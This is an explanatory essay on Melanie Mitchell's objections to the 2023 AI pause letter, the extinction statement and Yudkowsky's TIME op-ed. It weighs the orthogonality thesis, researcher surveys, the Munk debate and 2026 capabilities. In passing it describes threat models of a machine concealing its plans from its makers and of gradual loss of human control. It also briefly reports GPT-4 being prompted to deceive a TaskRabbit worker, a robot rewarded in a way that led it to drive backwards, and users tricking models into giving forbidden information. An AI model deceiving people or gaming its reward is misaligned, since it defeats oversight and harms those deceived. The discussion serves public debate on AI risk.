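# Melanie Mitchell's reactions to the 2023 pause letter, extinction statement and Yudkowsky's TIME op-ed

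## What did the three appeals of 2023 say, and what did Mitchell already think?

In the spring of 2023, three public appeals warned that artificial intelligence (AI) could endanger humanity. In March, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, asked AI companies to stop their biggest projects for six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had worked on the dangers of advanced AI for some twenty years, responded in TIME magazine that six months was far too little and that the work had to stop everywhere, indefinitely. In May, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many of the field's best-known researchers signed at least one of these appeals. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico, did not sign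 the pause letter, and she disputed all three appeals in her newsletter, in the press and in a public debate.

Mitchell studies how people and machines form abstractions and draw analogies. She earned her doctorate at the University of Michigan in 1990 under the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Her thesis, listed in her *Curriculum Vita*, was on Copycat, a computer model of analogy-making. Her book for general readers, *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*, came out in 2019, and her newsletter has the same title. She is not Margaret Mitchell, the AI ethics researcher who co-wrote the "Stochastic Parrots" paper and is quoted in many news reports on the pause letter.

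GPT-4, which the company OpenAI released in March 2023, is a large language model, a neural network trained to predict text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are built on these models. A training run is the computation, often on thousands of chips, that produces such a model. A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

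### Three different demands

The pause letter is dated 22 March 2023 but became news a week later, when Kahn (2023) reported in Fortune that more than 1,100 people had signed it, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. By 5 May it had 27,565 signatures. In *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute called on all AI laboratories to pause "for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and it wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. During the six months, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, with outside auditors to check compliance. The institute also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic content and legal liability for harm that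 AI causes. AI research in general and the use of products already on the market could continue.

In the letter, the institute described companies in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody, including their makers, can understand or reliably control. It then asked four questions. Two were about flooding the public with propaganda and automating away jobs, which existing systems could plausibly do. The other two were about nonhuman minds that might replace humanity and about losing control of civilization.

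Institute staff wrote the text in consultation with Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. Both signed it. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) says that the other signatories had no part in the drafting and that not all of them agreed with every word. The demand left open how anyone would tell, before building a system, that it would be "more powerful than GPT-4". In the same document, the institute proposed setting a threshold for the amount of computation used in training, but did not name a number.

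Yudkowsky's article appeared in TIME on 29 March. He respected the people who had signed the pause letter and thought their moratorium "would be better than no moratorium", but he refused to sign because the letter was "asking for too little to solve it". Nate Soares, then executive director of Yudkowsky's own organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, did sign. Yudkowsky worried about the point at which AI becomes smarter than people, which a laboratory might pass without noticing. He argued that nobody knows how to make a machine care about human beings, and that a far more capable machine that does not care about them will put their world to some other use. He compared a conflict with such a machine to a ten-year-old playing chess against Stockfish 15, a program no human can beat. Engineers usually learn from their failures, but he believed the first serious failure here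 would kill everyone who could have learned from it. AI had taken more than sixty years to reach its 2023 level, and he guessed that making superhuman AI safe could take at least half as long, which is around sixty times the length of the proposed pause.

So he asked for an indefinite, worldwide end to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. States would shut down the big computing clusters, track every specialised chip sold and cap the computing power anyone could use to train a model. The cap would have to fall over the years, because better algorithms need less computation to reach the same ability. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he wanted the others to be willing to destroy it by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. Some readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes. Yudkowsky denied it in a note of 31 March, saying that he meant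 conventional strikes, which a nuclear-armed target might answer with nuclear weapons, and that he still supported the taboo on using nuclear weapons first. He added that he did not expect any of this to happen.

The third appeal is a single sentence. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety announced in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that leading scientists and executives had signed it. The sentence calls for making it "a global priority" to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI, alongside other threats to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. Signatories included Bengio, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, along with the heads of the three most prominent AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. According to the center's preamble to the *Statement on AI Risk*, the purpose is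 to "open up discussion" and to let experts who worry about the worst outcomes see how many others do too. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told the New York Times that he had kept the text brief to unite people who might disagree on specifics, according to HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter*.

The extinction statement contains no policy, which probably explains much of its signature list. An executive could sign it and keep training new models. The pause letter would have stopped the next models at Altman's, Hassabis's and Amodei's companies, and none of the three appears among the prominent signatories that the Future of Life Institute lists for it. The extinction statement also gives no mechanism by which AI would cause extinction, no probability and no date, so a critic has to look for the argument in Yudkowsky's article or in the books of Russell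 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

The laboratories did not pause, and the demands have since moved closer to Yudkowsky's. According to the reference page *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, in October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until it has strong public support and there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Yudkowsky's institute has turned his outline into a draft treaty, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

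### The argument Mitchell brought with her

Mitchell had argued against fearing superintelligent AI before GPT-4 existed. In 2019 Russell published *Human Compatible*, a book on keeping very capable machines under human control, and a New York Times op-ed with the same message. Mitchell (2019) replied in the same newspaper with *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'*.

Russell imagined a superintelligent climate-control system whose only job is to bring carbon dioxide in the atmosphere back to its preindustrial level. Because human activity produces the excess, the system decides that the best plan is to reduce the human population to zero. Nobody wanted this outcome, but the objective didn't include human survival, and a machine more intelligent than its makers is hard to stop once it has started.

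Mitchell thought the story contradicted itself. Russell builds on Bostrom's definition of a superintelligence as one that outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including "general wisdom and social skills". The climate machine would need those skills to anticipate governments and get around the people who would try to switch it off. Yet it also seems to miss the obvious fact that people who ask for a cooler planet want to go on living there. In her view, a machine so lacking in common sense is not generally intelligent, and common sense would stop a machine from carrying out the plan.

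This argument rests on two claims. The first is that human intelligence is "a strongly integrated system", in which emotions, desires and a sense of self are inseparable from the ability to reason. The second is that a generally intelligent machine would develop its goals together with the rest of its intelligence, by living in human society and culture, rather than receive them from a programmer. Mitchell expected the machine's common sense, values and social judgment to restrain how it pursued those goals. She also doubted that such a machine would keep the speed and precision of a calculator. She cited Hofstadter, who had suggested that a thinking computer might not be able to add fast, since human neurons do fancy calculations all the time and this doesn't help people add up a grocery bill. She put generally intelligent AI "many decades, if not centuries" away, without giving an argument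 for the figure. She acknowledged "I can't prove it" about her claim that intelligence is inseparable from human limitations.

A longer paper, *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021), sets out the evidence she had in mind more clearly. It describes four fallacies behind overconfident forecasts about AI. Mitchell knew the field's booms and busts at first hand, having been advised when she finished her doctorate in 1990 to keep the words "artificial intelligence" off her job applications. The fourth fallacy is the belief that intelligence sits wholly in the brain. Mitchell countered it with research on embodied cognition, the theory that thought depends on the body. According to this research, the brain structures that serve cognition are richly linked to those that control the senses and movement, and many abstract concepts seem to rest on physical ones. She concluded that nothing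 in psychology or neuroscience supports a "pure rationality" separable from emotion and culture.

That is a large step, because all of this evidence comes from humans. It shows how evolution put together one kind of mind, but it is much weaker evidence about whether engineers could get powerful planning and prediction some other way. Mitchell concludes more carefully that it is "not at all clear" that these attributes can be separated. That leaves open the possibility that they can be, so it isn't a sufficient reason not to be scared.

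### Understanding a wish and caring about it

The standard reply to Mitchell predates her op-ed. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) called it the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. The name comes from geometry, where a point can move along one of two perpendicular axes without moving along the other. Bostrom defined intelligence narrowly, as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". A system can search for the best plan for any goal, whether curing a disease or counting grains of sand, and getting better at the search does not change the goal. For his argument, it was enough that an agent could have some standing desire strong enough to override whatever else it came to believe. He did not need the stronger doctrine, associated with David Hume, that beliefs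 alone never move anyone to act.

Russell gave a more everyday example in his October 2019 article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. Making a self-driving car a better driver, he argued, will not cause it to start refusing addresses divisible by 17. He also responded to an objection very close to Mitchell's. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had said that no program could be clever enough to subvert human society to achieve its goals without understanding the trouble it was causing people. Russell accepted that the machine "may well be aware" of the trouble, but wrote that if its objective leaves out human welfare, human problems are "none of its concern".

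This separates two ways the climate machine could go wrong. In the first, it takes its instructions literally, believes its makers wanted an empty planet, and would stop if someone explained that they didn't. More common sense would fix this, and Mitchell is right that a superintelligent machine is unlikely to make such a mistake. In the second, the machine understands that its makers would be horrified, but it was built to lower carbon dioxide, so their horror matters only as an obstacle to that goal. It can use its knowledge of what people want to work out what to hide from them, as a swindler does with his victim. More intelligence would not fix this failure and may make it worse.

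Russell's wording, in which the machine "believes the solution" is to remove humanity, suggests the first reading. Mitchell took it that way, opening her op-ed with machines "catastrophically misinterpreting human desires". Yudkowsky's article explicitly describes the second failure. So to the extent that her 2019 argument is about common sense, it does not address his article, the appeal she would later find the most extreme.

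Her claim about where goals come from is harder to dismiss. The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, and Bostrom says in a footnote that it does not imply it would be practically easy to give a superintelligent agent an arbitrary goal, or one that respects human beings. So the thesis can be true even if the machines people actually build, from human data and among humans, mostly end up with recognisably human values. Whether they do is an empirical question about training, which a definition cannot settle. But Mitchell's argument also requires that machines develop good goals, and upbringing in human society has produced plenty of intelligent people with terrible aims. Russell could use her own sentence, that a machine's objectives "will not be easily 'inserted' or 'aligned'", to describe the danger.

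She returned to the subject in December 2022 with a Quanta Magazine article, *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* Alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people mean, and she accepted that existing systems often fail to. For example, one programmer rewarded a robot vacuum cleaner for speed and penalised it for bumps on its front sensor, so it began driving backwards. She still doubted the orthogonality thesis and still expected a machine's goals to come from a "social and cultural upbringing", but she now put more emphasis on what science does not know. Russell had argued that when to start on a serious problem depends on how long the solution will take. Mitchell replied that without a better understanding of intelligence "we cannot even define the problem, much less find a solution".

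## Why did she refuse to sign the pause letter and reject the TIME op-ed?

Three months after the Quanta article, Mitchell responded to calls for immediate action on the problem. She wrote a newsletter post, *Thoughts on a Crazy Week in AI News*, at the end of the week in which the pause letter and the TIME op-ed came out. She had planned to spend that week finishing a paper on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of puzzles that test whether a machine can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples, but she got into an argument with a senator instead.

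### The senator's tweet

In late March 2023, Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, tweeted that ChatGPT "taught itself to do advanced chemistry". He wrote that nobody had programmed it to learn chemistry but it "decided to teach itself", and he warned, "Something is coming. We aren't ready." Mitchell replied that his description was "dangerously misinformed" and that "every sentence is incorrect". She explained in the post that the chatbot doesn't decide to do anything. Its makers designed it to build a statistical model of the text in its training data, which included plenty of writing about chemistry.

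Murphy's mistake was anthropomorphism, describing a machine as if it had human intentions, feelings or understanding. Other researchers objected too. Gizmodo reported that Timnit Gebru, a former co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team, asked him not to spread misinformation. Murphy answered angrily that he had been using shorthand and had not meant that AI would go rogue. He accused his critics of trying "to bully policymakers away from regulating new technology" by ridiculing anyone who didn't use the industry's terms.

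The accusation doesn't fit the people who corrected him. Mitchell, like Murphy, wanted transparency and accountability from technology companies. His reply made her feel terrible and "somewhat angry". Another critic, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, had helped write the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. He told VentureBeat that Murphy was probably just worried, but had fallen for talk of "alien intelligence". Venkatasubramanian wanted regulation sooner, starting with strict guidance for any system that a suicide hotline might use.

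Mitchell overstated her case, though. It is close to true that nobody programmed ChatGPT to learn complicated chemistry, because no engineer wrote the rules of chemistry into it and it gained the ability by training on text. Murphy was wrong to say that the software made a decision, but his conclusion that the country was unprepared doesn't depend on that.

### What stopped her signing

Mitchell heard about the pause letter the next day and agreed with parts of it. Like the Future of Life Institute, she wanted researchers to concentrate on making existing systems more accurate, interpretable and trustworthy, among other things. The last word on the institute's list was "loyal", which she found slightly creepy because it made software sound like a person. She decided not to sign because the letter mixed sensible proposals with what she called "breathless hype". The institute wrote that companies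 were racing to build "powerful digital minds", a phrase she considered a serious overstatement about the AI of the day. It also wrote, as if this were generally accepted, that AI systems "are now becoming human-competitive at general tasks".

The institute cited *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* for that second claim, a preprint in which Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft described experiments with GPT-4. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people at almost any mental task. Mitchell pointed out that the preprint had not been peer reviewed and that Microsoft's researchers were "hardly unbiased", since the company was OpenAI's main investor. Nobody outside the two companies could repeat the experiments, because nobody else had the version of GPT-4 the team tested. Outsiders could not see the training data either, so they could not check whether it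 included the test questions, or very similar ones, with their answers. Even if the results were robust, she found them hard to interpret. The institute's footnote also cites OpenAI's own technical report on GPT-4, but that doesn't help much, because OpenAI had an even more direct interest.

These are good reasons for a scientist not to put her name to the sentence. They show that the claim lacked public evidence in March 2023, not that it was false. If outsiders could not confirm that GPT-4 was as capable as Microsoft reported, they could not rule it out either. The institute was also asking for a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, so its case depended mostly on a forecast of where AI was going, which a bad citation about existing systems does not refute. Mitchell's own reason for not signing was more modest. She didn't want to "fan the flames of AI hype" and thought that her signature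 might.

The Future of Life Institute responded to the charge of hype in its FAQ of 31 March. It repeated that AI was "already human-competitive at a very wide variety of tasks" but cited no new source. Its argument from uncertainty was better. The institute said that it knew of no law of nature that would prevent AGI, that many leading scientists thought AGI achievable, and that several companies had made it their stated goal. "Perhaps we, and many others, are wrong about this", it wrote, but if not, the implications for society would be profound.

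It gave examples of what existing systems could do, for readers who still thought AGI was hype. Researchers had shown in 2022 that a model for designing drugs could generate new biochemical weapons. OpenAI had documented how people could prompt GPT-4 to trick a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit into solving a test meant to keep bots out.

Someone could agree with everything Mitchell wrote about "Sparks" and still want the pause. To oppose the pause itself, she would have had to argue that the risk was too small or too speculative to justify one, and she mostly didn't argue that in this post.

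### "Flames fanned!"

Mitchell saw the TIME op-ed as her fear about the letter coming true. She wrote that Yudkowsky's views surprised nobody in the field, since he had held them for decades, but it bothered her that TIME had given them a huge platform right next to a letter that famous people had signed. She also objected that the magazine had called him "a founder of the field [of AGI]". She added the words in brackets, and they change the meaning. The author's note to Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (2023) mentions his work on "aligning Artificial General Intelligence" and then calls him a founder of the field. TIME was crediting him with helping to found the study of how to make such machines safe. That field is much smaller than AGI, and the claim is easier to defend.

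Her criticism of his appeal to unnamed supporters was better founded. Yudkowsky wrote that "many researchers steeped in these issues" expected superhuman AI, if built under anything like current conditions, to kill everyone on Earth. He added that many people working on the systems also foresaw a catastrophe, and that more of them dared to say so in private than in public. He gave no names or numbers, so readers could not check either claim. Two months later Hinton, Bengio and many others signed the extinction statement, but they were agreeing that reducing the risk of extinction should be a priority, not that extinction is the most likely outcome, as Yudkowsky believes. A survey of AI researchers is a better test of how many share his fears.

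Yudkowsky also described AI systems as "giant inscrutable arrays of fractional numbers" and argued that nobody knows whether they are self-aware. Mitchell disliked this description because it breeds fear, which may help companies sell AI by making it sound powerful. She accepted that scientists still had much to learn about GPT-4, but thought they understood enough to know that it was "certainly not sentient for any useful meaning of the word".

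This is a weak reply to the op-ed as a whole, because Yudkowsky wrote in it that the danger does not depend on whether machines are conscious. His argument rests only on the claim that nobody can look inside a model and reliably tell what it will do in a new situation. Mitchell doesn't seem to disagree with that. In the same post she called for new approaches to understanding these models scientifically, and in *Jagged Intelligence*, her June 2026 essay in The Yale Review, she still referred to their "black box nature".

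For Mitchell, one of the worst moments of the week came on 30 March, when Peter Doocy of Fox News raised the op-ed at a White House press briefing. According to the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), Doocy quoted an expert's warning that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked, "Would you agree that does not sound good?" Reporters laughed, and Jean-Pierre referred to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and repeated that there was "a comprehensive process in place". When Doocy then asked whether President Biden was worried that AI could become self-aware, Jean-Pierre thanked him "for the drama" and moved on.

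Mitchell called Jean-Pierre's answers robotic and unhelpful, and wrote that more flames had been fanned. The exchange does support her worry about how such warnings spread. Yudkowsky had called extinction "the most likely result" of building superhuman AI, but Doocy presented it as a certainty. The laughter, though, suggests that the op-ed made the subject look silly in that room at least as much as it frightened anyone.

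Mitchell then asked whether calling the warnings "fear-mongering" meant she was putting her head in the sand, like the "asteroid-deniers" in the film *Don't Look Up*. In the film, politicians and television hosts dismiss astronomers who have found a comet heading for Earth. Mitchell answered that the questions weren't simple and that people needed to be clearer about their terms. She stood by her 2019 op-ed, but thought that only a better scientific understanding of intelligence could resolve the debate.

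The film's astronomers could calculate the comet's path, while nobody can do anything similar for superintelligence, which is a point in her favour. But her way of settling the debate has no deadline, and the companies were not going to wait for a science of intelligence before training their next models.

### How capable is AI now?

Those next models have undermined a good part of her objection to "human-competitive". In September 2026, Live Science reported in "Why would you ruin your career?" that OpenAI had published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a million-dollar prize question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

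*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its 2026 model, reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems. The model also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a successor to the puzzles Mitchell was writing about in the week of the pause letter, and used its moves more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels.

Her complaint about "Sparks" applies to the benchmark scores, because they come from the company that sells the model, but not to the Navier–Stokes result. There was no published solution for a model to memorise, though the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. The proof is also computer-checked, so mathematicians can verify it without access to the model that found it.

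AI does less well at ordinary office work. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, gives models tasks its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and grades the results as it would a person's. The two best models in the October round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%, according to Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) in *We tried to automate Epoch*.

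The next month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the group's standard for employees on any task. In research, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

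Epoch holds models to the high standard a specialist research group expects of its staff. A model can fall short of that and still compete with people at many tasks, and two of the Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. The gap is also closing fast. When Epoch researcher Anson Ho tried to hand over his own job to AI in February, it failed every task. "Human-competitive at general tasks" went beyond the public evidence when the institute wrote it, but it is a fair description of the best models in late 2026. Mitchell was right to object at the time, but someone who refused to sign a similar letter today would need a different reason.

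### Small kiwis

In her Yale Review essay, published before the autumn's results, she makes a subtler case. The journal chose the title; she had suggested "The Nature of AI's Intelligence", as she told readers in *On AI and "Jagged Intelligence"*. Jagged intelligence means excelling at some problems and failing unexpectedly on similar ones. Mitchell acknowledges AI's successes, including gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and help with long-standing problems in mathematics and biology. But she argues that a person who is good at one thing is usually good at similar things, and that this doesn't hold for AI.

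One of her examples is a word problem from researchers at Apple. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks double Friday's number, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. In 2025 the Apple team found that every model it tested did substantially worse on problems with irrelevant details like this one. Mitchell also writes that models struggle when someone rewords a question they had answered perfectly, and that they confidently summarise books that don't exist. Users can still trick them into giving out forbidden information.

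She thinks benchmarks hide such weaknesses. GPT-4 did very well on programming problems from before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones, which suggests that it had seen the earlier ones in training. In a 2018 study, a neural network that classified photographs of skin lesions was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture included a ruler, because doctors often measure the dangerous ones.

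Most of this evidence is about models that are no longer current, and the simpler failures seem to be fading. Mollick (2026), who used Claude Fable 5.2 before its release, judged in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the model was still jagged, but that the jaggedness was "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". He called it "almost" AGI, under a definition that covers only intellectual tasks on a computer and leaves out most whole jobs. This is one experienced user's opinion, not a repeat of Apple's experiment. The mathematical proofs can't settle the matter either, because Mitchell claims that brilliance on hard problems does not rule out blunders on easy ones.

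However, specific weaknesses do not last long. Epoch AI had reported that models did not get better with practice at the board game Earthborne Rangers. Once GPT-6 Astra was out, the best models played better than the median human, and occasionally as well as the top humans.

Her criticism of benchmarks has held up better than her examples. Hong and colleagues give similar reasons for distrusting high scores. They say that benchmark designers prefer tasks that are easy to grade and that companies sometimes train their models for the test. The 17-point gap between two models with nearly equal benchmark scores is the kind of surprise she describes. Even the benchmarks show some unevenness. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but 164 on its software index, behind Claude Fable 5.1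 at 167.

Mitchell also argues that a job is more than a list of separate tasks, because workers have to see how the tasks fit together and adapt when circumstances change. In 2016 Hinton advised people to stop training radiologists, saying AI would outdo them within five years. Ten years later, she writes, there is a shortage of radiologists.

### Minds, libraries and limits on computing power

The essay also explains why phrases like "digital minds" bothered her. Mitchell believes the metaphors people choose for AI affect the laws they make for it. Chatbots refer to themselves as "I", and companies market them as assistants, so people think of them as individuals. Some scholars prefer to class AI with writing, the printing press, libraries, markets and bureaucracies, all technologies for using what other people know and for coordinating large groups. On this view, AI will transform society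 gradually.

Her best example comes from copyright law. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, defended training AI on copyrighted books by comparing the AI to a person who reads textbooks and then creates new knowledge, an argument nobody could make for a library.

She applies the same reasoning to safety rules. If lawmakers see AI as a tool, they might regulate it like a new medical device or car design. If they see it as an agent with a humanlike drive for power that may go "rogue", they will want something "more aggressive", such as limits on the computing power companies may use to train models. Yudkowsky wanted such a limit, and the Future of Life Institute proposed a temporary one.

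This may well be how some people come to favour strict rules, but it doesn't show that the rules are wrong. Governments also restrict things they don't think have intentions, such as enriched uranium. The institute chose computing power because most researchers consider it a good proxy for how powerful a model is, and whether they are right doesn't depend on which metaphor one prefers.

The library comparison also fits recent AI systems less well. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can fill in online forms, install and test software, and fix problems it sees on the screen. Unlike a library, it takes many steps towards a goal someone has given it, and some of those steps could be harmful even if it has no humanlike desire for power. Treating AI as a tool also does not necessarily lead to gentler rules. In the United States, for example, a company has to show that a high-risk medical device is safe and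 effective before selling it.

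## Why did she call the case for extinction speculative, and has that held up?

Mitchell does not seem to have written about the extinction statement when it appeared on 30 May 2023. She gave her fullest answer on 22 June, arguing in a public debate in Toronto that AI poses no existential threat and that fears of extinction are speculation without scientific evidence.

Mitchell has argued that nobody has observed machines behaving in the way that would lead to disaster, that nobody has a sound basis for putting a probability on it, and that the extinction story makes no sense on its own terms. Each complaint is a way of calling the case "speculative," and some have held up better than others.

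The statement itself gave her little to dispute, since it says only that reducing the risk should be a global priority. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's press release went further and put the risk itself "on Scale with Nuclear War". That claim about the size of the risk needs evidence, and in the spring of 2023 people usually cited a survey.

### Half of which researchers?

As popularly reported, half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance that humans would go extinct because they could not control AI. The figure came from AI Impacts, a group that surveys researchers about the future of their field. Mitchell looked up the numbers that spring and was "not convinced".

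In 2022 AI Impacts contacted 4,271 researchers, and 738 of them, or 17%, responded. Respondents received different versions of the question about extinction. One version asked how likely it was that humans' inability to control advanced AI would cause their extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Only 162 people answered that version, and their median answer was 10%. So the "half of AI researchers" were about 81 people, or 11% of those who responded and just under 2% of those contacted. A column in Communications of the ACM repeated Mitchell's finding and called 81 people "hardly a solid basis" for such a claim, though it mistakenly described all 4,271 as respondents.

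If the 162 respondents had been a random sample of AI researchers, the share giving 10% or more would have had a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so the true figure would probably lie between 42% and 58%. The low response rate is a bigger problem than the small sample, because people who worry about AI may be more willing to fill in a survey about its future, and a bigger sample would not correct for that.

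Another 149 people answered a version of the question that didn't mention losing control of AI, and their median was 5%. Losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so the narrower question should not have the higher median. The groups were small and contained different people, so some of the gap may be chance, but it suggests that mentioning a specific danger raises people's estimates. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist who took the survey, complained that the organisers obviously weren't interested in an unbiased answer.

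Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, responded to such criticism in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025. She explained that everyone who completed the survey answered two questions about outcomes like extinction, drawn from four different wordings. The 162 were therefore the people who got one particular wording, and most of the others had answered other wordings rather than skipped the subject. AI Impacts had also repeated the survey in 2023 with 2,778 researchers. The median answer was 5% for three of the four wordings and 10% for the other. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

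So "half" is the top of the range, and "more than a third of those who responded" would have been safer. The larger survey answers the complaint about 81 people, but not the one about who chooses to respond. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* raised the possibility that it was biased towards alarm. (The Mitchell quoted there is Margaret.)

Tech Brew (2025) reported that in a University College London survey of 4,260 AI researchers, 54% saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33% thought the two were about equal and 9% saw more risks. Those who saw more benefits may still think there is a real chance of catastrophe. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and almost half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad one.

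The surveys show that many researchers take the possibility of extinction seriously, but that few share Yudkowsky's view that it is the most likely result. They don't measure the risk itself, since knowing how to train a neural network doesn't make someone good at forecasting extinction.

### The debate in Toronto

The motion on 22 June was "AI research and development poses an existential threat", according to Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023). Bengio argued for it with Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who heads the Future of Life Institute. Mitchell argued against it with Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, who had shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton.

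In her opening statement, outlined in Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, Mitchell considered three ways AI might wipe people out. She dismissed the first, a malevolent superintelligence, as unrealistic for the foreseeable future. She called the second, in which a well-meaning machine misunderstands its instructions, the fallacy of "dumb superintelligence". On the third, in which people use AI to help them destroy humanity, she said that terrorists can already find instructions for weapons online and would still have to get past all the institutions and technologies that protect a modern society.

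In an interview recorded before the debate, she told The Hub that this last scenario was "the only plausible one". Her confidence came partly from her study of complex systems, which she said are fragile but also resilient. That argument is reasonable for sudden shocks but weaker against an opponent who looks for gaps and tries again. Finding instructions is often not the hardest part of making a weapon, so an AI that could guide someone through the difficult steps would add something that a web search does not.

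Tegmark described a scenario in which people gradually give up control to AI until the economy no longer needs them. It requires no malicious machine or person, because companies, armies and governments that let AI make their decisions would outcompete those that didn't. When The Hub's interviewer put a similar idea to Mitchell, she said she saw no evidence that AI would become capable and autonomous enough to replace people in every part of life. Her answer depends on AI staying limited, and she did not argue that people would keep control if it didn't.

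Mitchell also compared fears of extinction to unfounded fears about vaccines, which can lead to harmful restrictions. But vaccines go through trials before the public gets them, so someone who insists that an approved vaccine is dangerous has to explain away a lot of data. Nobody has comparable data showing that superintelligent AI would be safe. Tegmark used medicine to argue the opposite of Mitchell's point. He wanted AI companies to have to persuade a regulator that their products are safe before selling them, as drug companies do.

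For much of the evening, the two sides were answering different questions. LeCun thought making AI safe was an engineering problem, like making jet engines safe, and that engineers would solve it. Bengio replied that anyone who proposes a solution has accepted that there is a problem. Jet engines are reliable because engineers took the danger of failure seriously, so LeCun's example supports Bengio's point at least as well as his own.

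Mitchell's main reason was that she thought the kind of AI that could threaten humanity was nowhere in sight. But the motion had no date, and she told The Hub that she couldn't possibly say what AI would be like in 500 years. Bengio said he would be worried even if superhuman AI were 20 years away, because preparing for it would take time. People normally plan that far ahead for power stations and pensions. The debaters also kept moving from whether the threat existed to whether governments should restrict AI, although a person can believe in the threat and still oppose a pause.

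LeCun, Mitchell's partner in the debate, told The Hub that he did not think scaling up large language models would produce human-level intelligence, but that if it did, "those systems will be intrinsically unsafe". He bet that such models would disappear within five years, in favour of something easier to control. Three and a half years later, they are still the basis of the leading systems and are far more capable. His concession matters more now because events have moved closer to the conditions under which he said he would worry.

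Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it. The voting system broke down at the end, so the organisers asked people to vote by email. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (Von Wendt, 2023) gives the first result as 61% to 39%, and a commenter adds a later tally of 64% to 36%. Munk Debates records a three-point swing and a win for Mitchell and LeCun. Nobody knows how many people voted by email, so the swing may be noise. Almost two thirds of those who voted still thought AI was an existential threat, though 92% of the audience had said beforehand that they were open to changing their minds.

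### Does the scenario make sense?

Mitchell's charge of incoherence goes back to her 2019 argument that a truly intelligent machine would have common sense. She had also used that argument in an earlier debate with Russell. According to *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, she said that a machine that burned all the energy in the universe to complete a simple task would lack common sense that even humans have, and would not deserve to be called truly intelligent.

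The usual reply is that a machine can understand what people want without caring about it. In his Hub interview, Tegmark drew a comparison with people who cut down a rainforest for money. They don't misunderstand the animals living there, but they want something else, and the animals die as a by-product. In Toronto, Mitchell's opponents argued that greater intelligence doesn't make anyone kinder. A commenter on Von Wendt's post still thought they had missed the chance to tell her directly that the machine would understand and not care.

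This is the weakest of her three complaints, because her opponents worried about a machine with the wrong goals, and common sense would not improve those goals.

### Numbers without a method

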